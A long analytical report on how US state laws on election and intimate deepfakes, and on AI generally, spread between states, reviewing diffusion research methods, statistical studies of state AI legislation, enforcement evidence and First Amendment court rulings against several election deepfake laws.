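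Comparing pairs of states is much more informative when researchers record the details of each law. Volden recorded six features of each state's insurance programme, so a state could move closer to one state's programme and further from another's. A study of election deepfake laws could record whether a law bans content or requires a label, how long before an election it applies, and who can sue. A state that chose a labelling rule would then count as moving towards Utah's labelling law and not towards Texas's ban.

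### Inferring a hidden network

Researchers can also look at which states have tended to follow which others across many policies. Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke (2014), in *Persistent Policy Pathways*, used the adoption dates of 187 policies to infer a network of influence for each year from 1960 to 2009. For each policy, their algorithm builds a tree that traces every later adoption back to an earlier one, using only the ties in the network. It searches for the set of ties that can explain the most policies, and penalises ties along which policies travel slowly. To predict adoptions in a given year, the researchers used only ties inferred from earlier years, so that no adoption was used to predict itself. The version that predicted best had 300 of the 2,450 possible ties, and policies took two years on average to travel along a tie.

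Only 10 to 20 per cent of these ties connected states that share a border, so a model that includes only neighbours may leave out most of the ways policies spread. Florida was also a much more important source than earlier rankings had suggested. It was the first to adopt a policy less often than New York or California, but those two states never adopted many of the policies it started.

As a check, Desmarais and colleagues searched newspapers for reports of laws "modeled after" those of a named state. States that the press described as models tended to have more outgoing ties, with a correlation of 0.70, or about 0.50 after an adjustment that reduced the weight of New York and California. They then added the number of a state's usual sources that had already acted as a variable in five published models of adoption. It improved the fit of four models but did not clearly improve the fifth,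 which covered restaurant smoking bans. In the lottery model, going from no adopting sources to seven raised the probability of adoption by 24 percentage points on average.

The algorithm can infer ties between states that did not influence each other. It did so when the researchers simulated policies that spread only because of states' own traits. For example, two wealthy liberal states that adopt the same laws a year apart can look like leader and follower. The method also cannot show who influenced whom on a single policy, because it relies on patterns that recur across many. *A Diffusion Network Event History Estimator* (2023) presents a newer technique that infers the network and estimates the effects of other variables in one model, whereas earlier researchers needed separate tools.

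The most useful test for deepfake laws would take a network inferred from other policies and check whether states adopted deepfake laws after the states they usually follow. Because deepfake laws would not have been used to infer the network, the test would not be circular. But states passed these laws so quickly that the results would be hard to interpret. Sixteen states adopted election deepfake laws in 2024 alone, and a state that acted in April had little time to respond to one that acted in March.

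### One result, three explanations

Even a well-estimated neighbour effect has more than one possible cause. Imagine eight states, one of which passes an election deepfake law in the first year. Three of the others border it and four do not. The second year goes like this:

| | States at risk | Adoptions | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border the first adopter | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Do not border it | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

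The odds of adopting are 2 to 1 for the bordering states and 1 to 3 for the rest, so the bordering states' odds are six times as high. The neighbour coefficient is the natural logarithm of 6, or about 1.8, which is a large effect. At least three explanations would account for it.

Suppose one state passes a deepfake law and two bordering states later pass similar ones. This could happen through learning, if legislators in the bordering states saw the first state use its law to stop a fake advertisement without trouble from the courts and decided that the law worked. It could also happen through emulation, if they never asked whether the law worked but did not want to look less modern than the state next door. A third possibility is a common shock, such as a fake recording of a candidate that spread through the region's shared television market. The first state happened to be in session and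 passed a law at once, while its neighbours had to wait until January and would have passed theirs whatever the first state had done.

The table is identical in all three cases. A larger sample would make the 1.8 more precise but no easier to interpret. Berry and Berry guarded against false neighbour effects by including each state's own traits in the model, so that similarities between neighbours would not be mistaken for influence. This works for traits that researchers think of and can measure, such as income. Here they would have to know about the recording and where people heard it. Adding terms for time to the model would not help either, because the shock reached only one region.

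Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, compare states under a common shock to people who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. They reviewed 114 diffusion studies and found that researchers had used geographic closeness to measure learning ten times, emulation eleven times and competition three times. A positive neighbour effect could therefore count as evidence for whichever mechanism researchers were looking for.

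Some researchers recommend measuring one mechanism well instead of several badly. A measure of learning has to include how well the policy worked elsewhere. For emulation, researchers need to show that adoption by other states made the policy seem more appropriate, and for competition they need to know which states are rivals.

Researchers can also look for influence more directly. Matthews and Boehmke describe studies that compare the wording of bills, as well as a survey that asked state legislators and agency officials where they look when considering new energy policies. Most of the connections that officials named helped predict adoption, even after the researchers accounted for shared borders and ideology. Berry and Berry had doubted such surveys because the officials behind the earliest laws have often left or forgotten the details. This is less of a problem for deepfake laws because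 nearly all of them date from 2023 or later.

### Why the timing of a study matters

Most studies of diffusion examine a policy that is still spreading. Mallinson and Jansa tested how much this affects the results, using 83 policies, on subjects from abortion to identity theft, that had each reached at least 42 states. For each policy, they first fitted an event history model to the data up to the fifth year in which any state adopted it. They then added the later years with adoptions one at a time, refitting the model each time, until they reached the end of the data. For lotteries, the first model covered 1964 to 1973 and the last ran to 2013, when 44 states had a lottery. Berry and Berry's original study of lotteries ended when only 27 states had one.

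Every model contained the same variables, including the share of neighbouring states that had adopted the policy, the state's ideology relative to earlier adopters, its income, its population and the professionalism of its legislature. Mallinson and Jansa wanted to see how much the estimates changed, and they stress that these were not the best possible models of any one policy.

The neighbour coefficient shifted substantially in models with fewer than about 20 adopters, and occasionally switched from positive to negative. With more adopters, it was mostly stable.

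Statistical significance did not stabilise in the same way. Researchers usually call an effect significant when its p-value is below 0.05, which means that an estimate at least this far from zero would occur less than one time in twenty if there were no real effect. Mallinson and Jansa expected p-values to fall and stabilise as they added adopters, but wrote that this expectation "proved to be completely wrong". The neighbour effect was significant in at least one model for only 22 of the 83 policies, or 27 per cent.

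The results varied among those 22 policies. For lotteries, the effect became significant in the second model and stayed so, which supports Berry and Berry's original finding. For tougher shoplifting penalties, it was significant only in the second model, and the p-value later rose above 0.9. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during criminal proceedings, the effect was not significant with 30 adopters, then became significant, lost significance at 40 and regained it at 48. Researchers who studied that policy a few years apart could therefore have reached different conclusions.

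The coefficients for ideology were steadier than those for neighbours, but their significance was just as erratic. For laws against hazing, ideology was significant only when the model included between 16 and 19 adopters. For living wills, it was significant in the first two models and then lost significance. Switching to the Cox model, a popular alternative that makes no assumption about how the hazard changes over time, made little difference. The same thing has happened in published research on medical marijuana laws. An early study, which Mallinson co-wrote, found that the laws spread between ideologically similar states, but the effect disappeared when the same researchers later added more adoptions.

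Part of this instability is noise, since a handful of adoptions is too few to reliably estimate the effects of ten or so variables. But the causes of adoption also change as a policy spreads. The first states to act tend to have the money and staff to experiment. Later ones wait for others to go first, and the last may act only when their politics change. An early study therefore measures what drives early adopters, even if its conclusions are about states in general.

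The count of 22 policies with a significant neighbour effect may be too high or too low. If neighbours had no effect, testing 83 policies once each would still produce about four significant results by chance, and testing each one repeatedly would produce more. The other 61 policies may include some where neighbours did matter but tests using the standard set of variables did not detect it. The safest conclusion is that neighbour effects are far from automatic, and that a single study finding one for a policy that is still spreading is weak evidence that the effect is real.

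### What this means for deepfake laws

Five states had election deepfake laws at the end of 2023, far too few for a study of how the laws spread. A year later there were 21, just past the point where Mallinson and Jansa's coefficients began to settle. There are now 33, enough to make a study worthwhile, but the sex-crime example shows that results can still reverse between 30 and 48 adopters. A study's findings would also describe only the states that have acted so far, and the other 17 may be responding to different pressures.

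Forty-eight states have adopted intimate deepfake laws, so the record is almost complete. However, about three-quarters of those states adopted them in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little variation in timing for a model to explain. The two holdouts, Ohio and New Mexico, also offer no support for the idea that states follow their neighbours, because each is surrounded by states that have adopted.

Both types of law have also spread too quickly for a yearly version of Mallinson and Jansa's test. For election deepfake laws, the fifth year with any adoptions was 2026, so the first model would already include all 33 adopters. For intimate deepfake laws, the number of states rose from 32 to 46 in 2025, so adding a full year of data would bring in too many states at once to show when the estimates changed. Researchers would have to use monthly data and record when each legislature was in session.

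Researchers can get more information by pooling several kinds of law in a single model. Matthews and Boehmke note that pooling helps to detect small effects but, in its simplest form, assumes that every policy spreads in the same way. Election and intimate deepfake laws had hazards of 0.24 and 0.78 in the same year, so they clearly need at least separate baselines.

Mallinson and Jansa suggest comparing similar policies that have spread to different extents, to learn why one spread further. Laws on intimate and election deepfakes suit this comparison well because the same legislatures considered both in the same years, with the same neighbours and much the same technology in the news. Geography alone therefore cannot explain why sixteen states have a law on intimate deepfakes but have never passed one on election deepfakes.

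### What each explanation predicts

Adoption dates alone cannot distinguish between the explanations, so researchers need to look for evidence that fits one better than the others. The table below shows what they would expect to find if each mechanism were the main cause. These predictions follow mostly from the definitions of the mechanisms, and real laws will often fit more than one row. For instance, a party network can pass on lessons, and a scandal can lead legislators to look for a model bill. The table omits competition because, outside digital replica laws, a state gains little obvious advantage over its rivals by regulating deepfakes.

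The last column may be the most revealing because the rows differ on what should happen when a law fails, whereas all of them are consistent with a state adopting a law after another state did. Matthews and Boehmke cite work by Volden showing that states abandon policies that went badly elsewhere, especially in states with a similar ideology. This pattern fits learning, and the role of ideology suggests that states pay more attention to failures in states with similar politics.

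| Explanation | Whom states follow | How fast | With what wording | After a failure elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | States whose laws worked, or whose problems are similar | Slowly at first, because results take time to appear | Borrowed, with changes where earlier laws ran into trouble | They drop the idea or redesign the law |
| Emulation | Large or admired states | Quickly, once those states have acted | Copied closely, including any flaws | Little changes while the policy remains respectable |
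| Model legislation | The organisation that wrote the text | In clusters, soon after the text comes out | Closer to the model bill than to any state's own drafting | They keep using the text until the organisation revises it |
| Partisan networks | States run by the same party | Fastest where that party has a trifecta | Similar within a party and different between parties | They react more to failures in states run by their own party |
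| Common shock | Nobody | In a burst at the first session after the event | Similar aims in independently written text | The failure has no effect, but a new event sets off another burst |

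## What have statistical studies of state AI laws found?

Researchers have done statistical studies of state AI laws in general and of narrower subjects such as self-driving cars. They disagree about whether neighbouring states influence each other, but nearly all find that a state's own money, expertise or politics matters. Nobody appears to have published an event history, network or text-reuse study of deepfake laws.

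### Research on deepfake laws themselves

Most studies of deepfake laws describe what the laws contain. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo sorted bills by theme and charted who sponsored them. In *Criminalizing Deepfakes*, Fichtner and Strader (2026) collected 89 laws that 41 states enacted between January 2018 and May 2025. They found that sponsors came from both parties and that definitions varied widely. They used the dataset to classify what the laws prohibit, though a dataset like theirs could also be used in an event history model.

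Goldberg (2025), in *States Legislating Against Digital Deception*, studied lawmakers' reasoning more directly by transcribing what they said in committee hearings on election deepfake bills. The legislators worried about election security, their own reputations and voters' access to true information. Goldberg concluded that older laws mostly did not deal with these risks. Counting how often legislators mentioned other states' laws in the same transcripts would provide more direct evidence of influence than adoption dates.

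The data for a text study also exist. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,804 state and federal AI bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They used topic modelling, which groups documents by words that tend to occur together, and merged the resulting topics by hand into seven clusters. The largest cluster, synthetic content and generative AI, had 542 bills, 497 of them state bills. It includes bills on watermarks as well as deepfakes.

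Pham and colleagues searched their whole collection for sentences borrowed from three model bills, but none of the three is a deepfake bill. A researcher could look for borrowing among deepfake bills by comparing the 497 state bills with each other. That makes about 123,000 pairs, which an ordinary computer could easily compare.

### An early study of AI laws in general

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, used event history analysis to study why some states passed AI laws before others. Their data covered 181 bills from NCSL's database for 2018 to 2022, 27 of which were enacted. The laws they describe varied widely in subject. Delaware told its agencies to plan for workers losing jobs to AI, Colorado barred insurers from using discriminatory algorithms, and Alabama sought to promote AI innovation.

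The study's table of state-years starts in 2017. One version of the analysis dropped states after their first AI law, and another kept them in so that they could adopt again. Both versions included 15 explanatory variables, ranging from income and education to the professionalism of the legislature, meaning roughly how well paid, well staffed and close to full-time it is. Two of the variables measured influence from other states, by recording whether any bordering state, or any state with a similar ideology, had passed an AI law by the previous year. Neither had a significant effect.

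Economic conditions were more closely related to adoption. States were less likely to pass AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators avoided taking up AI when voters were worried about work because they did not want to seem indifferent to jobs. States with larger economies were more likely to adopt, as were states where Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers, but these two results were significant only at a p-value below 0.10, not 0.05. The governor's party, the legislature's average ideology and the state's vote for Donald Trump were not significantly related to adoption.

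Because most bills fail, the researchers also analysed proposed bills. Unemployment and inflation again had negative effects, and neighbouring states again had no effect. Democratic trifectas no longer mattered, but legislators in states that favoured Trump were less likely to propose AI bills. In a third analysis, the researchers scored how far each state's bills had progressed towards the governor's signature, and the results were much the same as for adoption.

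### How much can 27 enactments show?

Fifteen variables are a lot for 27 enactments. A common rule of thumb, which some statisticians consider too strict, calls for about ten events per variable, so 27 events would support two or three. The version limited to each state's first law had fewer than 27 events because Illinois, the researchers report, had passed at least two laws. They also had to drop one variable, whether the same party controlled both chambers, because it predicted adoption perfectly, which happens easily when events are rare.

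The result for neighbours is therefore only weak evidence that neighbours don't matter. Suppose there were 280 state-years, half of them with an adopting neighbour, and 18 of the 27 enactments fell in that half and 9 in the other. States with an adopting neighbour would have acted at twice the rate of the others, which is a large effect, yet a simple test would give a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Adding 14 other variables would normally make the effect even harder to detect. Mallinson and Jansa also found that neighbour estimates are unstable below about 20 adopters, which is another reason for caution.

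A more basic problem is that "AI law" covers many different policies. If Illinois restricted hiring algorithms, this kind of model would count Indiana as following its neighbour whether Indiana then copied the restriction or only set up a committee to study AI. Grouping unrelated laws together can easily hide the influence that states have on each other's laws on a particular subject.

The economic results are also less reliable than they appear. Parinandi and colleagues used the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so it cannot explain why one state acted and another did not. It also has at most six values over the six years studied, and anything else that changed nationwide in those years could produce the same pattern. Unemployment does differ between states, but it rose sharply almost everywhere in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative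 sessions short. The model accounts for time only with a linear trend, which cannot capture a single unusual year. Some of the apparent effect of unemployment may therefore reflect shortened sessions rather than voters' economic worries.

The study's data also predate most deepfake legislation. NCSL last updated the list in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released and when only Texas and California had election deepfake laws.

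### A newer result that points the other way

Hemant Bhargava and Mark Soliman reached the opposite conclusion about neighbours in preliminary results described in UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* They found that enactments in neighbouring states significantly predicted a state's own, and compare this to keeping up with the Joneses. They started with about 1,500 bills from NCSL's database and removed nearly 400 that were unrelated to AI, which left 1,116 bills from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 175 became law, and at least 40 states had passed one or more.

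Bhargava and Soliman had more than six times as many laws as Parinandi and colleagues, so they may have detected a real effect that was too small to show up earlier. But AI laws also became more common nationwide between 2020 and 2025, and in a model that handles time badly, this shared trend would look like influence. Bhargava and Soliman do not describe their model, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. Even a real neighbour effect would fit learning or a regional shock as well as it fits the emulation implied by the comparison to the Joneses.

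While cleaning the data, they found that about a quarter of the bills in a widely used database were irrelevant. Other researchers who rely on the database may be counting some of those bills as AI policy. Parinandi and colleagues used a shorter, earlier list and checked what had happened to each bill.

### How legislators voted

Parinandi and colleagues also studied individual votes, which gave them far more observations. They collected over 1,700 votes from 32 final roll calls on AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Two coders read each bill and decided whether it was about consumer protection. They included a Colorado bill on when state agencies could use facial recognition in that category, but not a Utah law creating AI partnerships between universities and companies.

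Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote for consumer protection bills, but most still supported them. The estimated chance of a yes vote was 84 per cent for Republicans and 99.8 per cent for Democrats. Party and ideology had no consistent effect on votes on the other bills. Bills that reach a final vote usually pass, so these figures are weak evidence of how the parties treat bills that never get that far.

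The parties also moved apart on AI bills over time. Parinandi and colleagues measured how differently Democrats and Republicans voted on each bill and found that early AI votes divided the parties less than other votes did, but by 2022 the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote on all subjects. There were only about eight AI roll calls a year, so a few contentious bills could shift the average considerably, and the researchers make no causal claim about the trend. A separate study, *How new issues become polarized*, examines AI's development as a party issue over the same four years and includes a survey of state legislators.

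In several of the voting models, legislators were more likely to support AI bills when unemployment and inflation were high, which conflicts with the adoption study's finding that states were less likely to adopt AI laws in those conditions. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators see the value of AI laws in hard times but wait for the economy to recover before passing them. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their idea that legislators fear how an AI law would look to voters, because recorded votes are public.

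### Pairs of states

Two other studies use dyadic models. One, a Penn State study called *Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026), examines the security of the AI that state agencies use. The risks include data breaches, biased algorithms and adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately misleads an AI system. The study found that economic capacity and institutional professionalism drove adoption, but geographic proximity did not. Parinandi and colleagues had found no effect of legislative professionalism. Perhaps professionalism matters more for security rules because they are technical and hard to write without expert staff.

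The result for geography means that states were no more likely to follow nearby states than distant ones, but they may still have followed other states. Most of the ties that Desmarais and colleagues inferred joined states that do not share a border, so states could influence each other heavily without geography having any effect. The results for capacity are also consistent with influence. Shipan and Volden found that larger cities were better at learning from others, and a well-staffed legislature may adopt laws quickly partly because it has people to study other states' laws.

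Researchers have found much stronger signs of influence in laws on self-driving cars, which are older than most other AI laws. Nevada authorised these vehicles in 2011, and other states followed over the next decade. In *The Future of AI Is in the States*, Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues (2023) mapped the laws that states passed between 2010 and 2023. Eighteen states had authorised testing on public roads, but only five had privacy laws for the data the vehicles collect. Mallinson and colleagues suggest that privacy rules may spread less because they take more time and expertise to write and carry out.

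They also noticed that northeastern states tended to be cautious, while southern states such as Texas and Florida were more permissive. This pattern alone cannot show whether neighbouring states influenced each other or were already alike.

*Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (2024) combines a dyadic model with interviews. It reports "substantial evidence for interstate learning", aided by intergovernmental organisations and the private sector. This is the best evidence so far that states influence each other on AI, because the people interviewed can explain where they got their information.

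One state may appear to learn from another, however, partly because the same lobbyists have worked in both. A company that tests cars in Arizona can tell legislators in Ohio how Arizona's rules have worked, but it also has a stake in what they conclude. Mallinson and colleagues point out that firms can set up where the rules suit them and then press other states to change theirs.

### State traits and the fate of bills

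Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, asked what kinds of states pass AI bills. They used 386 bills that the Brookings Institution had tracked by 20 October 2025, with at least one from every state. Using qualitative comparative analysis, they scored how far each state belonged to categories such as "high income" or "Democratic-leaning", then looked for combinations of categories that regularly go with an outcome. Unlike a regression, which estimates the separate effect of each variable, this method allows for several routes to the same result. It also treats success and failure as separate questions, since the reasons bills fail may not be the reverse of the reasons they pass.

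Few of the bills had passed or failed, so Denford and colleagues looked at which states had bills that had not passed, had not failed or were still active. They found four combinations that went with bills not passing:

- a weak business environment;
- a workforce with little advanced or technical education;
- high incomes and Democratic-leaning voters;
- a Democratic governor in a Republican-leaning state.

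Bills in states with a less educated workforce also tended to sit in committee rather than fail. Denford and colleagues think legislators there lack local experts to help them improve a bill. They speculate that powerful technology companies slow bills down in richer Democratic states. Both explanations are plausible, but the analysis does not test either.

All six traits in the analysis describe the state itself: its income, its record on reducing poverty, its workforce, its business environment, its governor's party and how it votes. None measures what other states had done. The data also cover only one point in time, so they don't show which states acted first. If Ohio had copied all its AI laws from Michigan, the analysis would still have attributed Ohio's record to Ohio's own traits. It is therefore not evidence for or against diffusion. The analysis could have included a seventh trait,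 such as whether a state bordered one that had already passed a similar law.

The data have problems too. Denford and colleagues describe the bills as coming from the 2025 sessions, but Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, a companion article, describes bills from January 2023 to October 2025. MultiState counted almost three times as many AI bills in 2025 alone, so the sample is far from complete. The analysis of why bills pass also depends on knowing which ones did, but Denford and colleagues repeat Dawson and colleagues' mistaken finding that no bills on intimate images or child abuse material had become law.

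### Why richer states seem both more and less successful

In the 2025 doctoral dissertation *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim examined over 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Bills were more likely to pass if they had more co-sponsors and if their sponsors were politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. They were less likely to pass in states with larger economies and more educated populations. Denford and colleagues also found that more AI bills fail in richer states. But Parinandi and colleagues found that states with larger economies were more likely to adopt AI laws, and the Penn State researchers found that economic capacity drove adoption.

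These findings are compatible because some are about bills and others are about states. A state that introduces 100 bills and passes 5 has a success rate of 5 per cent, while a state that introduces 4 and passes 1 has a success rate of 25 per cent. The first state does worse in a study of bills, but it has five times as many laws and probably passed its first one earlier. The same distinction applies to deepfake laws, because a legislature that rejects many deepfake bills may be unusually interested in the subject.

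Kim also compared the wording of the bills and found limited copying between states. Much of the similarity came from legislators reintroducing their own failed bills in later sessions or filing duplicates in the same session. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper from April 2026, found that copying between states mostly involved definitions. It covers a similar number of bills from the same years as Kim's study, so it is probably not independent confirmation. Counting similar bills without first removing pairs from the same state will greatly overestimate diffusion.

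### Which findings could apply to deepfake laws?

The table compares the studies by what each can say about influence between states.

| Study | Policy | Years | Laws or bills | Measure of influence | Finding on influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parinandi and colleagues | AI laws of any kind | 2018 to 2022 | 27 laws from 181 bills | Earlier adoption by a bordering or ideologically similar state | No significant effect |
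| UC Davis | AI laws of any kind | 2020 to 2025 | 175 laws from 1,116 bills | Enactments in neighbouring states | Significant positive effect (preliminary) |
| *Regulating AI in State Governments* | Security of AI in state government | Published 2026 | — | Geographic proximity within pairs of states | No effect |
| *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* | Self-driving cars | Published 2024 | — | Pairs of states, plus interviews | Substantial evidence of learning |
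| Denford and colleagues | AI bills of any kind | To October 2025 | 386 bills | None | Not tested |
| Kim | AI bills of any kind | 2017 to 2025 | Over 600 bills | Shared wording | Limited copying between states |

The most consistent finding is that state capacity matters, but it explains deepfake laws poorly. Connecticut, Illinois and New Jersey are wealthy and have never passed an election deepfake law, while Idaho, Montana and South Dakota have smaller economies and part-time legislatures and have all passed one. Nearly every state has an intimate deepfake law, so capacity could affect only how soon a state passed one. Capacity probably matters less for deepfake laws because, as CAID noted, they are simpler to write than broad regulation. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi named institutional capacity and party alignment as important for AI policy, but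 was discussing consumer protection and economic development. Parinandi also said the field was in its early days.

The effect of unemployment is unlikely to carry over to deepfake laws. Parinandi and colleagues attribute it to voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI, and a ban on fake videos of candidates does not threaten anyone's job. The 2024 surge in deepfake laws did coincide with low unemployment and falling inflation, but it also came in a presidential election year, when anyone could make a convincing fake cheaply. National figures are not enough to separate these causes.

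The partisan results apply only loosely to deepfake laws. Parinandi and colleagues found a gap between the parties on bills that protect consumers from companies and agencies. Most deepfake laws instead target individuals who make or share fakes, and Fichtner and Strader found sponsors from both parties.

The evidence is mixed on whether neighbouring states influence each other's AI laws, and deepfake laws don't clearly support either view. Ohio and New Mexico have not followed their neighbours in passing laws on intimate deepfakes, but these two cases don't show whether neighbours affected when the other 48 states passed theirs.

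It is easier to apply Kim's finding that states borrow little from each other and the conference paper's finding that they mostly borrow definitions. Idaho and Oregon, for example, share "reasonable person" wording in their election laws' definitions of a fake. A text study of deepfake laws should therefore compare definitions separately from penalties and enforcement. If two states shared a definition but disagreed about whether to ban a fake or label it, a single similarity score for the whole bill would hide the disagreement.

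Researchers found that states learned from each other's laws on self-driving cars. Similar learning is plausible for deepfake laws, since NCSL briefs legislators on both subjects. However, states had more than a decade to watch each other's rules for self-driving cars. Most of the states that passed their first election deepfake law in 2024 did so that spring, before they could have seen how one another's laws worked in an election. They could have learned from the five states that had acted earlier. Interviews with the drafters of the 2024 bills could show which of those five states' laws, if any, they had read.

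## Have states learned from how earlier deepfake laws worked?

A legislator studying another state's deepfake law might want to know whether it reduced deception, would survive in court, or helped its sponsors. Acting on the answer to any of these questions would count as learning, but each kind of learning would leave different evidence.

Legislators who learned from an earlier law's effects would wait until it had been in force for at least one election. In hearings they would cite complaints and prosecutions from other states, and their bills would fix whatever had gone wrong. Legislators who learned whether such laws survive in court would change their bills soon after a ruling, mostly at the points the judge had criticised. Those who learned that such laws bring political rewards would talk about lopsided votes or good publicity elsewhere, and they might copy a law that nobody had enforced.

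### Enforcement and effects

Two months after the 2024 presidential election, *Regulating Election Deepfakes* (Larkin, 2025) compared the election deepfake laws of 18 states. It found "no apparent prosecutions" under them and called the laws largely symbolic.

Prosecutors did bring charges in the best-known case of 2024, but under older laws. That January, robocalls using a fake version of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. The state charged the man responsible with 26 crimes, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission separately fined him $6 million for breaking caller ID rules. New Hampshire passed its deepfake law after the calls, so other states could learn from the case only how the older laws worked.

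An absence of prosecutions is hard to interpret. The laws may have deterred people, there may have been few fakes to prosecute, or the laws may be too hard to use. Goldberg gives reasons to suspect that they are too hard to use. In Texas, prosecutors must prove that whoever made the video meant to deceive, and also meant to injure a candidate or influence the election. In other states, candidates who sue usually need a court order before the vote, and they must show that they are likely to win before the other side has to hand over any evidence. After the New Hampshire robocalls, a court took three months to hear a request for such an order, and some deepfake laws apply only in the 90 days before an election, or for an even shorter period.

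Montana's regulator investigated complaints under the state's deepfake law in 2026. Two state lawmakers running in Republican primaries complained about mailers that showed them waving a pride flag and wearing a button with pronouns on it, according to Drew, in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*. Three candidates filed complaints, and in April the state's Commissioner of Political Practices told the group behind the mailers that he was investigating. In August he concluded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss all three complaints, according to *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), an announcement by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents the group. The group had sued by then, and the state ended up with a court order against it and imposed no penalties.

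The Kansas Press Association summarises some evidence on whether labels work. In two experiments from 2025 with 7,579 Americans, people who saw warning labels on misleading AI-generated images were less likely to believe the posts. Labels that only identified an image as AI-generated had little effect on people's willingness to share it. Another study found that people rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, so labels may also make people doubt things that are true.

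It is also unclear how many campaigns use labels. By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI in that year's campaigns. About seven in ten had no AI disclosure. Many of those ads may not have needed one, since the count includes ads that used AI for purposes other than deceptive impersonation.

Most adopters acted too early to use any of this evidence. When twelve states passed their laws in the spring of 2024, only the Texas and California laws had been in force during a midterm or presidential election.

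The twelve states that acted in 2025 and 2026 did so even though apparently no state had prosecuted anyone under these laws during the 2024 election. Maryland set a maximum prison sentence of five years, and Louisiana set one of two years. Legislators there may have believed that the earlier laws had worked as deterrents, but they had little evidence of this.

### Court challenges

Court rulings give legislators clearer lessons. Under the First Amendment, a law that restricts speech because of its content usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that false speech is generally unprotected, although states can still punish narrower categories of falsehood, such as fraud and defamation.

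| Law | What it does | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 (2024) | Bans deceptive election content, but allows satire with a label | Blocked in October 2024, struck down in August 2025 |
| California AB 2655 (2024) | Makes large platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users report | Struck down in August 2025, under appeal |
| Hawaii Act 191 (2024) | Bans deceptive election ads unless they carry a label | Struck down in January 2026 |
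| Minnesota's 2023 law | Bans deepfakes meant to hurt a candidate or sway an election, even with a label | In force, with no ruling on free speech |
| Montana SB 25 (2025) | Requires disclosure on deepfakes in campaign material | Blocked in September 2026, but only for the group that sued |

The California case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, posted a parody of a campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and signed both California bills on 17 September. Kohls sued the same day, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page on the case by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers represent him.

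In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Judge John Mendez explained why AB 2839 failed. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections and cited the New Hampshire robocalls as an example of the danger. But the law punished only fakes that could hurt a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, not flattering ones, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. It also let almost anyone who received a fake sue, and required only that harm be "reasonably likely". He found that California had not shown that fact-checking, public education and existing laws on defamation and privacy would be inadequate.

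California argued that the law often required only a label. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute reports that Mendez rejected this argument too, because the required disclaimers would ruin the satire. The label had to be at least as large as a video's largest text, and Kohls's lawyers said it would not fit on his video.

Mendez had ruled against the platform law, AB 2655, earlier that month, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported. California appealed in September 2025. The plaintiffs' reply, filed in March 2026, deals with AB 2655, so it isn't clear whether the state is also defending AB 2839. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

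Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law on 30 January 2026, the last working day before its restrictions were due to apply to that year's elections. The law had looked safer because a label protected any ad, satirical or not. Video labels had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as any others, and altered material had to cite the original. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Like Mendez, Park found that the state had not ruled out less restrictive options such as counter-speech and media literacy campaigns. She also considered the law too vague, because people had to guess whether a post created a "risk" of harming a candidate's prospects.

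Minnesota's ban is stricter than Hawaii's law but is still in force. In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused to block it during a lawsuit by State Representative Mary Franson because she had waited 16 months after it passed to challenge it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). X Corp., the company behind the social network X, also sued. The judge threw out its claim that federal law on platforms overrides the ban, as MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported, and in December 2025 found that X had not shown the law could harm it (Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*). None of these rulings decided whether the ban violates the First Amendment, so the fact that it has lasted longer than Hawaii's law doesn't show that Minnesota's approach is legally safer.

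In Montana, the group behind the mailers won its injunction on 16 September 2026. Judge Susan Watters found the group's fear of enforcement reasonable, given the complaints and the commissioner's response to them (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*). The commissioner's promise to drop the complaints did not end the case. The law required disclosures (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*), so the ruling was another defeat for a labelling requirement.

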